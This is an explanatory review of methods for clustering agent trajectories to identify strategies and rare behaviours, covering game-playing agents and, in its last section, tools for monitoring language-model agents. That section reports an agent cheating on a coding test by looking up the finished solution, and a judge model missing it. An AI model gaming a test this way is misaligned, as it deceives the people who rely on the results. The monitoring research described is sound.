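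The test also provides little evidence about whether clustering can discover unknown or rare strategies. Each strategy made up exactly a quarter of the data, people had already named all four, and box surfing wasn't among them. If one of the checkpoints used another strategy in 1% of its games, there's a 37% chance that none of its 100 trajectories would include it. Otherwise, there would typically be only one or two examples among the 400 trajectories. A harder test would mix ten games of box surfing into 390 games of ramp defense and check whether the ten form a group.

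### Are newer populations as varied as they look?

A self-play population can have many policies but few distinct strategies. *PopGen* (2026) studied agents that have to meet at one of four landmarks. It ran five experiments, each with four policies from separate training runs, and had each policy play 20 episodes with a copy of itself. The four policies covered all four landmarks in only one experiment, and in another they all chose the same landmark.

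Chance alone explains much of the duplication among separately trained policies. If each policy picked one of four landmarks at random, four policies would cover all four only 9% of the time, and 2.7 on average. Duplicates are even more common when one strategy is easier to learn than the others. In *PopGen*'s tests on Overcooked, a cooking game, the agents mostly put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or served the soup.

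A clustering that finds few strategies in such a population may be correct. Adding checkpoints didn't help in these two games, because earlier versions of an agent did the same things less skillfully. But in capture the flag and hide-and-seek, earlier versions used different strategies, perhaps because their opponents kept forcing them to change.

Competition doesn't produce every possible strategy, though. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that self-play searches for the most robust solutions, not for all the ways to beat a given opponent. A strategy missing from the clusters may still be possible in the game, and agents from another training run may use it.

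Some recent studies of self-play don't use clustering. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) trained a team of attackers against a team of defenders and counted four behaviors that the researchers had defined. Across 100 runs, the attackers used two of these, attacking in tandem in more than 98% of episodes and flanking in more than 94%. Such counts are easier to interpret than clusters, but they leave out any behavior the researchers didn't define. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) presents selected replays of an agent that learned the strategy game Generals.io through self-play. In a very few games, the agent got stuck in dead ends between mountains. The replays show that this happens, but not how often, or which other behaviors are as rare.

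Language-model agents can vary widely in behavior even when they all run the same model. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) had two identical copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro compete at programming and reports that their behavior differed greatly from match to match. In the one match it traced in detail, early choices led the copies to diverge. A few matches are therefore a poor sample of what such agents do.

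In *AgentGarten* (2026), a new version of hide-and-seek, pretrained models control one hider and one seeker by writing short programs. After each round, they save what they learned as written skills. Analysts can read these skills directly, which they couldn't do with the 2019 agents. But an agent may not use a skill it has saved, and it may do things it never writes down, so analysts still need the recordings.

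When researchers cluster games between many different agents, small clusters can be misleading. *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS* (2025) grouped recordings of programs that play a simple strategy game. The programs weren't a self-play population, but the same problem can arise in one. A few games by two of the programs, MixedBot and Tiamat, landed in a separate cluster with games by other types of agents. The cluster looked like a rare style of play only because these agents had all lost to an early rush of enemy workers, before they had time to show any style of their own. Some other recordings ended up beside those of PassiveAI, a program that does nothing, because the agents in them had crashed or failed to start.

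## What has clustering shown about single game-playing agents?

When every episode comes from one fixed agent, differences between clusters can only come from the situations the agent met, how it reacted, and chance. The StarCraft II study by Sequeira and colleagues is a useful first example because one of its agents follows written rules that the clusters should match.

### Three agents in the same thousand battles

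The agent commands a small army at the bottom of a map and has to destroy an enemy command center at the top. Three lanes lead there, and impassable terrain blocks each one half the time. Two siege tanks may defend the command center, and enemy reinforcements may arrive partway through. Two guarded buildings stand halfway up the map, and an army that defeats a building's guards usually gains reinforcements of its own. The most valuable building is the Starport, which is present in half the battles. It provides Banshees, aircraft that fly over the terrain and that no enemy unit in this game can shoot down. If terrain blocks all three lanes, capturing the Starport is the only way to win. A battle lasts at most 250 steps.

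The team generated 1,000 random starting situations and had three agents play each one. The first agent, called the expert, follows the first of these rules that applies:

1. If the center lane is open and nothing defends the command center, attack it.
2. If the army has Banshees, attack the command center with them alone.
3. If there is a Starport with weaker guards than the army, attack the Starport.
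4. If there is a clear path to the command center and its defenders are weaker than the army, attack it.
5. If either building has weaker guards than the army, attack that building.
6. Otherwise, do nothing.

The second agent is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the third acts at random. The expert destroyed the command center in 52% of its battles, the learned agent in 13%, and the random agent in 4%. The learned agent was the best of several the team trained, but 64% of its battles ran out of time. Its weak play didn't matter much, because the study was meant to describe agents whether or not they played well.

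The team then clustered 900 of the expert's battles and, separately, 900 of the learned agent's. Both times, four clusters got the best score.

| Agent | Battles | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 245 | The path is blocked and there is no Starport. The army often captures a building but ends up losing all its units. |
| Expert | 224 | The army stays put, or captures one building and then stays put. |
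| Expert | 224 | The path is open, and the army advances straight toward the command center. |
| Expert | 207 | The army captures the Starport, and the Banshees destroy the command center while the ground units stay still. |
| Learned | 535 | The army tries to capture a building, then wanders around the middle of the map and seems to avoid the enemy. |
| Learned | 205 | The army loses all its units while attacking a building. |
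| Learned | 158 | The army captures the Starport, then attacks the command center with Banshees. It often moves its ground units out of the way. |
| Learned | 2 | The team gives no description. |

The expert's clusters match its rules well. The cluster of 207 combines rules 3 and 2, which are two stages of one plan. The cautious cluster mostly shows the expert falling back on rule 6 when it runs out of things to attack.

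This was a fairly easy test, though. The expert always follows the same rule in the same situation, so clusters of similar situations would also match the rules. Only 60 of the 4,179 numbers describing each expert battle were about battlefield conditions. The rest described patterns of action, but those also depend on the situation, since an army can advance on a Starport only if there is one. The four groups were also about equally large, which suits most clustering methods.

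For the learned agent, nobody knew the right answer in advance. Its most useful cluster contains 158 battles, and the agent destroyed the command center in 70% of them, or about 111. If its overall win rate of 13% held across the 900 battles, it won about 117. So nearly all of its wins came from the Starport plan, which can't be seen from the win rate alone.

### Turning a cluster into a sentence

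The formulas that describe each cluster use temporal logic, a language for statements about the order and duration of events. One of the search program's two templates links a condition C to an action A:

F( C AND X( G[0, d; r](A) ) )

F means "at some point", X means "from the next step on", and G[0, d; r] means "at least a share r of the time over d steps". In one of the best formulas for the learned agent's cluster of 158 battles, the agent has aircraft at some point (C), and the aircraft then spend at least 90% of the next 100 steps advancing and attacking whatever they meet (A, with d = 100 and r = 0.9). This was true of 39% of the battles in the cluster and almost none of the random agent's.

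The team added the share r because learned agents are a little erratic. An agent that attacks 95% of the time would fail a formula that requires it to always attack. The second template links an action to a goal, as in "the army attacks until it has aircraft".

The program scores each formula by comparing p, the share of the cluster's battles in which it is true, with q, the share of the random agent's battles:

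score = p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q)), provided that p is at least q

The comparison with random play filters out things that happen to any army. But it doesn't compare the clusters with one another, so a formula can describe a cluster without distinguishing it from the others. For example, "the command center is eventually gone" was the top condition for three of the expert's four clusters, and it was true in 40%, 72% and 100% of the battles in those clusters.

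The formulas for the expert were easy to recognize as its rules. The formulas for the learned agent were less consistent, and the team used them partly to judge what the agent had not learned. No formula captured the wandering in the cluster of 535, so the team suggests that it comes from indecision when the agent has no aircraft and isn't a learned tactic. That is plausible, but the program can only build formulas from the 51 features that the team recorded, such as whether the army is advancing on a building. It would also find no formula for purposeful wandering that those features don't describe.

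### The cluster of two

The two remaining battles are 0.2% of the learned agent's 900 battles. The algorithm put them in their own cluster even though it was dividing the battles into only four clusters. Sequeira and colleagues weren't looking for rare behavior. They reported the cluster's size, said two battles were too few to characterize a common behavior, and drew no conclusions from its formulas.

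The clustering separated the two battles from the rest, but nobody explained them. That would require finding out what they share that other episodes lack, and when and why the agent behaves that way. Without an explanation, the two battles could show a rare strategy, a normal reaction to a rare situation, or an accident.

The published table seems to have swapped the labels of this cluster and the cluster of 205. It lists formulas that were true in 96% and 85% of the two battles, which is impossible. Every share listed for the 205 is 50% or 100%, which would fit a cluster of two. According to the table, the agent also eliminated both guarded buildings in all 205 battles, although it did so in only 5% of its battles overall.

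If the labels are swapped, the agent eliminated both buildings in each of the two battles, and at some point its army was worth more than the enemy's. But eliminating both buildings can't be the whole reason the algorithm isolated these battles. The agent did so in about 45 battles (5% of 900), and about 43 of them ended up in the large clusters.

The scoring formula is also unreliable for such a small group, because it uses the share of battles and ignores how many there are. A tactic that appears in one of two battles and never in random play scores 10.8, while the aircraft formula, which was true in about 60 battles, scores 8.2.

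Someone could have learned more by watching the two replays and comparing them with the other agents' battles from the same starting situations. Running the learned agent many more times from those two starts would have helped distinguish a habit from an accident. Simply recording more battles would have been slower, because at the observed rate of two in 900, collecting 20 examples takes about 9,000 battles. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.8%.

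If the replays had suggested an explanation, the next step would have been to define a way to measure it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, point out that research on explaining such agents lacks a formal definition of behavior as a pattern of actions across many episodes. They define a behavior measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy. An example would be the share of battles in which the agent eliminates both buildings and then attacks the siege tanks. An analyst could then use the measure to check whether other training runs produce the same behavior. The paper also discusses how three existing methods could be adapted to explain a measured behavior, but it doesn't include a working tool. An analyst would also have to think of the measure first, and a cluster without a description doesn't provide one.

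The StarCraft team also mention that their clustering looks for frequent patterns over whole battles, so it may miss strategies that depend on a few key decisions. They suggest cutting battles at those decisions and analyzing the pieces. But the random agent might never reach the same decisions, so the formulas would need a different baseline.

### Which strategies make the list?

*Strategy Extraction in Single-Agent Games* looks for sequences of events that lead to a goal, such as killing a ghost in Pacman. It ignores rewards when comparing games but uses them to determine the goals. In the Pacman example, the program played 100 episodes and calculated an average reward of 11 from the first half. In the second half, it treated any event worth more than that as a goal. A power-up was worth 50 and a ghost 200 or 400, so both qualified. The search therefore excludes odd behavior that leads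 only to events worth little or nothing.

For each goal, the program compared 100 successful games with 100 random ones, and the researchers repeated the procedure 50 times. In all 50 runs, the program found that Pacman picks up a power-up before killing a ghost. In Dungeon Crawler, where the agent has to find a key and escape through a door, the program found in 98% of runs that the agent collects a gun and kills a monster, and in 98% that it collects a sword and kills a monster.

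Other results were less sensible. The key is no use against monsters, yet 88% of the runs produced "collect key, kill a monster" as a strategy. Only 68% produced the simplest way to open the door, collecting the key and unlocking it, while every run included a longer version that added getting a sword and killing a monster. The agent usually does all of these things in a successful game, so the method has difficulty identifying which ones are necessary.

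The published table omits strategies that fewer than 60% of the runs found. This threshold applies to runs rather than games, but it still excludes strategies that the agent rarely uses. The method keeps only what two games share, so a strategy has to appear in at least two of the 100 successful games. If the agent uses a strategy in 1% of such games, it will appear at least twice in only 26% of runs. For that figure to reach 60%, the agent would have to use the strategy in about 2% of such games, even if the rest of the method worked perfectly. The researchers saved the counts for everything they found, so their records may include some rare strategies.

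Strategies that turned up only occasionally called for caution, because small samples can create false ones. The key's average weight for killing a monster, which measures how typical the key is of success, fell from 0.75 with samples of 10 games to 0.22 with samples of 200.

### Correcting a car's mistakes

Remman and Lekkas used clusters to find situations in Mountain Car where a trained policy made poor choices. The car lost one point for each step it took before reaching the top of the hill. It normally starts near the bottom of the valley, but they started it from 100 evenly spaced combinations of position and speed. This made unusual situations as common as ordinary ones, which is a sensible way to look for mistakes that rarely show up in normal use.

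Remman and Lekkas concentrated on situations where the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal directly. In one cluster, the policy accelerated to the right, apparently to drive straight up the hill. One episode that began this way reached the goal, but in another the car turned back for a longer run-up. They guessed that the car in the second episode should have gone left from the start. When they forced it to accelerate left for the first step, its total reward rose from 17 to 22, meaning it arrived five steps sooner. In another cluster, the policy first accelerated one way and then the other. Forcing the car to accelerate right for the first three steps raised the reward from 37 to 41.

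These improvements are real, but each comes from a single starting point, and the researchers don't report whether the same corrections help from nearby starting points. The clusters showed where similar beginnings led to different results, and the researchers used their knowledge of the task to work out a better action. They acknowledge that in such a simple task, this knowledge alone might have been enough to find the mistakes.

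Rare maneuvers probably fared worse, because of two choices in the clustering. First, each cluster had to contain a segment with at least roughly the average number of close neighbors. If the average is 20, a maneuver that appears in only five segments can't form a cluster unless other segments are close to it. The algorithm labeled many segments as noise for this kind of reason. Second, Remman and Lekkas assigned each noise segment to the nearest cluster so that every segment had a label, which mixed unusual segments back in with common behavior. They plan to refine this step in future work.

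### Frequent and infrequent patterns in Pong

Alicioglu and Sun, in *Use Bag-of-Patterns Approach to Explore Learned Behaviors of Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to list infrequent as well as frequent behavior. They studied two agents that play the table-tennis game Pong, one trained with the DQN algorithm and the other with PPO. Their method describes each moment with a five-letter code for the ball's horizontal and vertical position, the paddle's position, the action and the reward. It then groups moments that have the same code, without calculating distances.

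The DQN agent's most common code, "ddcbb", appeared 68 times in one game. It means the ball is at the bottom right, the paddle is in the third of four zones from the top, and the agent presses "fire", which doesn't move the paddle. The researchers traced back six steps from common codes like this one and identified five routes that the ball often takes toward the agent.

They then counted how often each agent won or lost a point on each route in two games. The DQN agent won both games and scored 38 of its 42 points on a single route, mostly by keeping its paddle still. Alicioglu and Sun call this "defensive mode" and conclude that it keeps the ball returning along the same path. The PPO agent lost both games, moved up and down a lot, and had no comparable habit.

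The infrequent routes also suggest a weakness that a summary of the DQN agent's most common behavior would leave out. The agent missed 5 of 46 balls on its most common route, but two of only three on a route where the ball bounces in from the upper right. An opponent that could send the ball that way more often might beat it, though three balls are far too few to be sure.

The study covers only some kinds of rare behavior. Its routes come from common codes, and it excludes any route that appeared only once for each agent. The table includes routes that appeared only once for the DQN agent because they appeared more often for the PPO agent.

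### Clusters of failures

The segment method of Rishav and colleagues put several kinds of failure in separate clusters. In the maze, running into walls had its own cluster, separate from the one for being stuck at a wall. In Seaquest, one cluster was for being killed. For a simulated running cheetah, one cluster contained falls from which it recovered.

These failures may not have been rare. The recordings came from partly trained agents that had reached at most a third of the best performance, and such agents probably failed often. The first version of the paper names the behaviors but doesn't list how often each occurred. A fully trained agent might fall only once in a thousand runs, and these results don't show that such a fall would get its own cluster.

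Rishav and colleagues say they aimed to find patterns that recur across multiple trajectories, so they weren't searching for one-off events. They also tuned the grouping to produce clusters that people could interpret. In the maze, they chose the setting that gave the most clusters and the clearest differences between them, which produced 12 clusters from only 16 codes.

The method can also explain a new action by assigning it to one of the behaviors. For each cluster, the team trains a network to imitate the agent's actions in that cluster's segments. When the agent acts, the program gives the action the label of the cluster whose network predicted it most closely. The program has no "none of these" option, so even an action unlike anything in the recordings gets an existing label. A large error from even the closest network would be a sign of something new, but the program uses the errors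 only to choose the label.

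## Do the clusters match real strategies?

The most direct check is to mix trajectories from several known policies, hide which policy produced each one, and see whether the clusters match the policies. The hide-and-seek test did this with four checkpoints but gave no error rate. Hu and colleagues argue that a cluster should contain trajectories that a single policy could have produced, and they scored two methods of this kind on eight tasks.

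### Two methods that look for the policy

Policy-Guided K-means works like k-means, but has policies in place of centers:

1. Assign each trajectory at random to one of k clusters.
2. For each cluster, train a network to imitate the actions in its trajectories.
3. Move each trajectory to the cluster whose network gives its actions the highest probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no trajectory changes cluster.

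In the team's tests, this never took more than 20 rounds. The result depends heavily on the random start, so they run the procedure several times and keep the run whose networks predict the actions best. They also start with more clusters than there are policies, then merge similar ones until the number of clusters equals the number of policies, which someone studying an unfamiliar agent wouldn't know.

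The Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder uses one encoder and one decoder for all the trajectories. The encoder turns a whole trajectory into an embedding z. The decoder then has to predict each action from z and the current observation alone. It can already see the situation, so z helps most if it records how the agent tends to choose. For each trajectory, training tries to reduce

−Σ log π(a_t | s_t, z) + α · ‖z − nearest center‖²

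The first term is small when the decoder predicts the actions well. The second is small when z lies close to one of k learned centers, so minimizing it gathers the embeddings into groups. Another term pushes the centers apart, up to a distance of 1. Without it, the network could make the second term tiny by shrinking all the embeddings and centers toward a single point, which wouldn't separate anything.

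### Scoring the match

Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much the clusters C reveal about the true labels L, which here are the policies:

H(L) = −Σ p(l) · log p(l), summed over all labels l

I(C, L) = H(L) − H(L | C)

NMI = 2 · I(C, L) / (H(C) + H(L))

H(L) is the uncertainty about which policy produced a randomly chosen trajectory, and H(L | C) is the uncertainty that remains once you know its cluster. The NMI is 1 if the clusters match the policies exactly and 0 if the clusters and policies are independent. Splitting one policy over several clusters raises H(C) and so lowers the score. Merging policies also lowers it, but perhaps less than you'd expect. A clustering that puts two of three equally common policies into one cluster and the third in its own still scores 0.73.

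Four of the tasks use recordings of simulated robots. In each, half the data comes from a mediocre policy and half from an expert one. The other four are simple navigation tasks. In Takeball, each policy fetches a different one of four balls. In Diagonal, five policies take different routes to the opposite corner. In Pathfollowing, one policy tends to go up first, one tends to go right first, and one favors neither direction. In Extra, the policies seek, avoid or ignore two special squares.

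| Task | Policies | Policy-Guided K-means | Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder, then k-means | k-means on returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Ant | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Hopper | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Diagonal | 5 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.10 | no rewards |
| Takeball | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | no rewards |
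| Pathfollowing | 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 | no rewards |
| Extra | 3 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.04 | no rewards |

Policy-Guided K-means scores between 0.92 and 1.00 on six of the eight tasks. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, though, sorting the episodes by their returns works nearly as well. Takeball and Diagonal are better evidence that the clusters match real strategies, because their policies differ in how they do the task and there are no rewards to distinguish them.

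The ordinary variational autoencoder never scores above 0.10, although it has the same encoder and decoder design as the Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder. This may be because it pulls all the embeddings toward a single bell curve, and a decoder that receives the current observation can often predict the action without using the embedding. Not every autoencoder does this poorly. The model that Omidshafiei and colleagues used on hide-and-seek also had several centers, and it separated the checkpoints well.

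### The missing test of rare policies

Hu and colleagues collected the same amount of data from every policy in the navigation tasks, for example 20,000 trajectories each in Takeball. The robot data were also split about evenly. So these results don't show whether either method would recover a policy that produced 1% of the trajectories.

NMI would be a poor score for such a test because it can favor a clustering that loses a rare strategy. In the example of a thousand episodes with two forks, the true groups have 495, 495 and 10 members. A clustering that merges the ten rare episodes into a common strategy scores 0.97, higher than Policy-Guided K-means scored on Ant. A clustering that isolates the ten perfectly but splits one common strategy in half scores only 0.81. It would be better to report, for each true policy, what share of its trajectories ended up together and what else was in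 the same cluster.

Policy-Guided K-means also handles small groups poorly. Each cluster has its own network, and a network trained on only a few trajectories overfits them badly. Hu and colleagues found that this can make small clusters disappear during training.

### Policies that rarely conflict

The failures on Pathfollowing and Extra both occur because the policies behave too similarly. In Pathfollowing, the policies make conflicting choices only near the start, so one network can imitate all three with little loss. In Extra, a policy that avoids the special squares and one that ignores them may take nearly the same path on some maps, and the trajectories from those maps contain almost nothing that could separate the two.

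A rough calculation shows that the incentive to separate such policies is weak. Suppose two equally common policies differ in only one of 40 steps. A single network has to guess at that step, which adds log 2, or about 0.7, to its loss on each trajectory. If the network gives each of the other 39 actions a probability of 90%, raising that to 92% would reduce the loss by about 0.9, which is more than it would gain by telling the policies apart.

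The problem is much worse when one policy is rare. If one of the two policies produces only 1% of the trajectories, a single network can give that policy's action a probability of 1% at the step where they differ. Averaged over all trajectories, this adds 0.056 to the loss, a twelfth as much as before. Raising the other probabilities from 90% to 90.2% would reduce the loss by more than that.

Increasing the number of centers from four to eight raised the Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder's score on Pathfollowing from 0.18 to 0.35. On Hopper, it lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.46, because the extra centers split policies that fewer centers would have kept whole. An analyst without labels also can't rely on loss to choose the best run, because Hu and colleagues found no clear relation between a run's loss and how well its clusters matched the policies on either Pathfollowing or Extra.

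### When several groupings fit equally well

Sometimes the trajectories don't determine the right clustering, even in principle. Hu and colleagues explain this by comparing clustering to coloring a graph. Each trajectory is a dot, and a line connects two dots if no single deterministic policy could have produced both trajectories. Any coloring that uses k colors and gives connected dots different colors is a valid way to assign the trajectories to k policies.

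Different groupings can fit the same trajectories equally well. Suppose an agent turns left at a junction in trajectory x and right at the same junction in trajectory y. In trajectory z, it starts in another room and never reaches the junction. Only x and y conflict, so with two policies, z can go with either one, giving {x, z} and {y} or {x} and {y, z}.

In that example, the only uncertainty is where one trajectory belongs, but the policies themselves can also be uncertain. For example, two robots might each start in either the kitchen or the hall and make a single turn, with recordings that show both turns in both rooms. One robot could always turn left and the other always right, or one could turn left in the kitchen and right in the hall while the other does the opposite. Both explanations account for every recording. If the two rooms are equally common, the two groupings have an NMI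 of 0 with each other, so if one is correct, the other gives no information about which robot made each recording.

Hu and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of Takeball. Four numbered balls were shuffled among four fixed places each time, and each policy always fetched the ball with its own number. The clustering almost always grouped the trajectories by the place the agent went to, not by the ball's number, so an analyst who trusted the clusters would have concluded that the agents chose balls by place. Both groupings explain the data, but a network can learn to go to a fixed place more easily than to look for a number. The method found the true policies only when it started from a grouping that already had an NMI above 0.6 with them.

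*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) gives a more hopeful result, proving that under certain conditions, sufficiently long trajectories determine the groups, though not their labels. For example, if each episode were long enough to take a robot through both rooms, the robot that always turns left would be easy to tell from the one that turns left only in the kitchen.

Their groups differ in two ways: in what the agent wants and in how consistently it acts on it. The probability of an action is

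π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ )

where Q(s, a) is the action's value, V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ is called the temperature. If two actions have values of 0.8 and 0.2, an agent with λ = 0.1 picks the better one 99.8% of the time, and an agent with λ = 1 picks it only 65% of the time. Their trajectories may look quite different although they have the same goal. A method that assumes one temperature for everyone can mistake the erratic agent for an agent with another goal.

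This distinction would be useful for clusters like the StarCraft agent's aimless wandering, which may be indecision or a strategy of its own. But the proof requires a finite set of states and known probabilities for how each action changes the state, which rules out most language-model agents. It also applies to the complete distribution of trajectories, whereas a rare group may be too small to identify in a finite sample.

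### Do the same clusters come back?

A cluster that represents a real strategy should reappear when someone repeats the analysis. Single runs of Policy-Guided K-means often fail this test. On HalfCheetah, half of the runs matched the policies almost perfectly, but the average score was only 0.495, so the rest must have scored close to 0. On Hopper, only a quarter of the runs succeeded. Keeping the best-fitting of several runs solved most of this problem, but the analyst has to know that one run isn't enough.

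Other researchers have repeated one well-known study of trajectory clusters. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, wanted to explain an agent's decisions by pointing to the experience behind them. Their agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, without playing themselves. The method has five steps:

1. Turn each recorded trajectory into an embedding by averaging a network's outputs over all its steps.
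2. Cluster the embeddings with X-means, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters.
3. For each cluster, train a new agent on all the recordings except those in the cluster.
4. To explain a decision, find the new agents whose choice differs most from the original agent's.
5. Among these, pick the one whose training data changed least, as measured by the embeddings. The cluster missing from its training is the explanation.

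Deshmukh and colleagues clustered 60 trajectories from a small grid world with lava, 717 from Seaquest and 1,000 from HalfCheetah, after cutting the last two sets into short segments. They got ten clusters for the grid world, eight for Seaquest and ten for HalfCheetah, and named some of them, for example "falling into lava", "filling oxygen" and "running with head down".

Training without a cluster tests whether the cluster matters, not just whether it looks sensible, but the test needs a comparison. In Seaquest, the new agents disagreed with the original in 90–94% of cases, whichever cluster was missing. This narrow range suggests that much of the disagreement comes from retraining on different data, not from removing a particular behavior. Leaving out a random set of segments of the same size as the cluster would show how much.

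In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) use a similar method for robots that have to balance two goals, such as speed and saving energy. They point out that if leaving out a cluster makes the robot worse at both goals, the reason may simply be poorer training data, so they look for clusters whose removal makes the robot better at one goal and worse at the other. That is better evidence that a cluster matters, but a cluster that matters can still contain several strategies.

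Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the original study. The clusters varied from run to run, and the team confirmed recognizable behaviors only in the grid world. Even there, trajectories in the same cluster tended to have the same length when the dataset had 60 trajectories, but not when it had 250.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to granularity, meaning that the number of trajectories affects how fine the clusters' patterns are. That is plausible, especially as X-means may choose a different number of clusters when it has more data. But if clusters vary between runs anyway, a pattern can also vanish by chance. Clustering many random sets of 60 trajectories from the 250 could separate the two explanations. If the pattern returns in most sets, the amount of data is responsible.

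Ten clusters from 60 trajectories leave only six per cluster on average, which makes chance patterns likely. Normalized mutual information (NMI) can measure how well two clustering runs agree, but it's misleading with so little data. Two random divisions of 60 trajectories into ten clusters of six have an average NMI of about 0.34. With 250 trajectories in ten clusters of 25, the average is 0.08. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

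Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) also repeated the study, in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, and were more positive. They tried another way of clustering and concluded that the method works. Both reproductions found some support for the original results, but they don't establish that the method produces the same clusters each time.

### Situation or strategy?

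A cluster can be stable without matching a strategy. Path length, for example, depends partly on how far from the goal the agent starts. The StarCraft expert's clusters may also reflect its starting situations.

One test is to run the agent several times from each start. The clusters may reflect only the starts if the repeats always land in the same cluster, but if they land in different ones, the agent's choices or chance events must be responsible. When neither the agent nor the game has any randomness, every repeat is identical, so the analyst has to compare different agents from the same starts instead. In the StarCraft study, all three agents played the same thousand battles, but Sequeira and colleagues clustered each agent's battles separately. Clustering them together would show whether battles group by start or by agent.

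The reverse test, running one agent from many starts, would have exposed the mistake in the early version of Takeball. An agent that always fetches ball 3 goes to all four places as the balls move around, so its episodes would spread across all four clusters.

Another test shuffles the cluster labels. Suppose agents A and B each play 50 battles in which the center lane is open, and a cluster called "advance" contains 45 of A's battles and 25 of B's. To see whether this could be luck, a program shuffles the cluster labels among these 100 battles thousands of times. A gets an average of 35 of the 70 "advance" labels, and usually between 30 and 40, so 45 is very unlikely to be luck. The program should shuffle labels only among battles with the same kind of start. If it also mixed in battles where the lane is blocked, and A had played fewer of those, a difference between the starts could look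 like a difference between the agents.

A cluster that represents a strategy should help predict what the agent does next. To test this, the analyst trains one model to predict actions from the current state and another to predict them from the state and the episode's cluster, then compares the two on new episodes. The program should assign the cluster from the first part of each episode, and the models should predict only the actions in the rest, because a label based on the whole episode already contains information about those actions. The analyst should also report results separately for each cluster, because an average can hide the results for rare ones.

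A strategy of making a single early choice may fail this test, since nothing later in the episode depends on that choice. The test also can't distinguish between two groupings that make the same predictions, as with the places and ball numbers in Takeball.

### Do clusters help people predict an agent?

Even accurate clusters are of little use if people can't learn from them. There seems to be no published user study of whether cluster summaries help people predict what an agent will do, and the closest studies measure other things.

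Deshmukh and colleagues showed an action in the grid world to ten people who already understood that world well, and asked which trajectory best explained the action. In 70% of cases, they chose a trajectory from the cluster that the method had picked. When the participants could mark every relevant trajectory, nine of them marked one of the method's two choices, but the method's other choice was marked no more often than a random trajectory. The study measures whether people agree with the method's explanations, but they could agree because an explanation looks sensible and still be unable to predict what the agent would do in a new place.

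Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their own study with 20 people and said they couldn't support the claim that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision. Feng and colleagues also expanded the human study, and their results suggest that the explanations are harder to understand in more complex environments. This is a concern because people need more help in those environments. Rishav and colleagues found that people preferred explanations based on segments, but this doesn't show that people understood them better.

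Other kinds of summary have done better on tests of understanding. According to *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), earlier research showed that selected examples of an agent's actions can help people anticipate what it will do. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) compared state graphs with diagrams that show which agents did which tasks and in what order. In a study with 20 people, participants answered questions about the agents significantly better with the diagrams. Each diagram describes only one episode, though. To summarize many episodes, the team suggests showing a representative one, such as the most frequent, which would leave out any rare order of tasks.

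In a proper test of clusters, one group of people would see a few episodes from each cluster, along with the cluster's size, and another group would see the same number of random episodes or highlights. Both groups would then predict the agent's behavior from new starting states. These should include states where the agent sometimes uses a rare strategy, and people should estimate how often it does. Otherwise, they could score well by learning only the most common strategy.

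## Can clustering find misbehavior that nobody was looking for?

A language-model agent's trajectory is mostly the text of its messages, its calls to tools such as a command line or web browser, and the tools' replies. People usually check this text for misbehavior with written rules or a second language model acting as a judge. Both methods work best when someone has already thought of the misbehavior.

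An agent taking a coding test looked up the finished solution in the project's stored history. Zhong and colleagues showed this action to a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". When they added that agents were known to copy solutions this way, the judge flagged the same action immediately. This was a single trial, and looking through a project's history often is routine. But it shows why a judge may need a warning about misbehavior that nobody knows about yet. Zhong and colleagues built their tool, Hodoscope, to help people discover such misbehavior.

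### Comparing groups of agents

Hodoscope looks for actions that are much more common in one group of trajectories than in others. The groups can be different models taking the same test, or one model working on different sets of tasks. The tool works in six steps:

1. **Summarize.** A language model describes each tool call in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. It leaves out the names of files and projects, and has to describe failed actions as failures.
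2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
3. **Project.** t-SNE places the actions on a two-dimensional map.
4. **Estimate density.** For each group, the program replaces every action with a small smooth hill and adds up the hills. The total is high wherever the group has many similar actions.
5. **Subtract.** The program compares each group's density with the average of the others.
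6. **Rank.** It lists the group's actions in a suggested order for a person to read.

The reviewer, not an algorithm, picks out clusters by looking at the colored areas on the map, then clicks on a few dots and reads the original actions behind them.

The second line of a summary is a guess about motive, and if the model classifies a lookup as routine, it will probably describe the motive as routine too. This matters less for clustering than for a judge, because the summaries only have to place similar actions near one another, and a person then decides whether those actions are a problem.

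### The density difference

The comparison in step 5 uses this formula:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of f_h(p) over all other groups h) / (K − 1)

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p on the map, and K is the number of groups. For example, suppose five models take the same test, and an analyst looks at three places on the map:

| What the actions there do | Density for model A | Average for the other four | Difference |
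|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.005 |
| Look up old code | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Write a plan before editing | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

Model A runs tests far more often than it looks up old code, but every model runs tests, so Model A differs little from the others in that respect. The lookups are uncommon but stand out more. Planning stands out even more, although it is harmless. Zhong and colleagues expect such harmless differences to appear, and leave the reviewer to separate cheating from ordinary differences in style.

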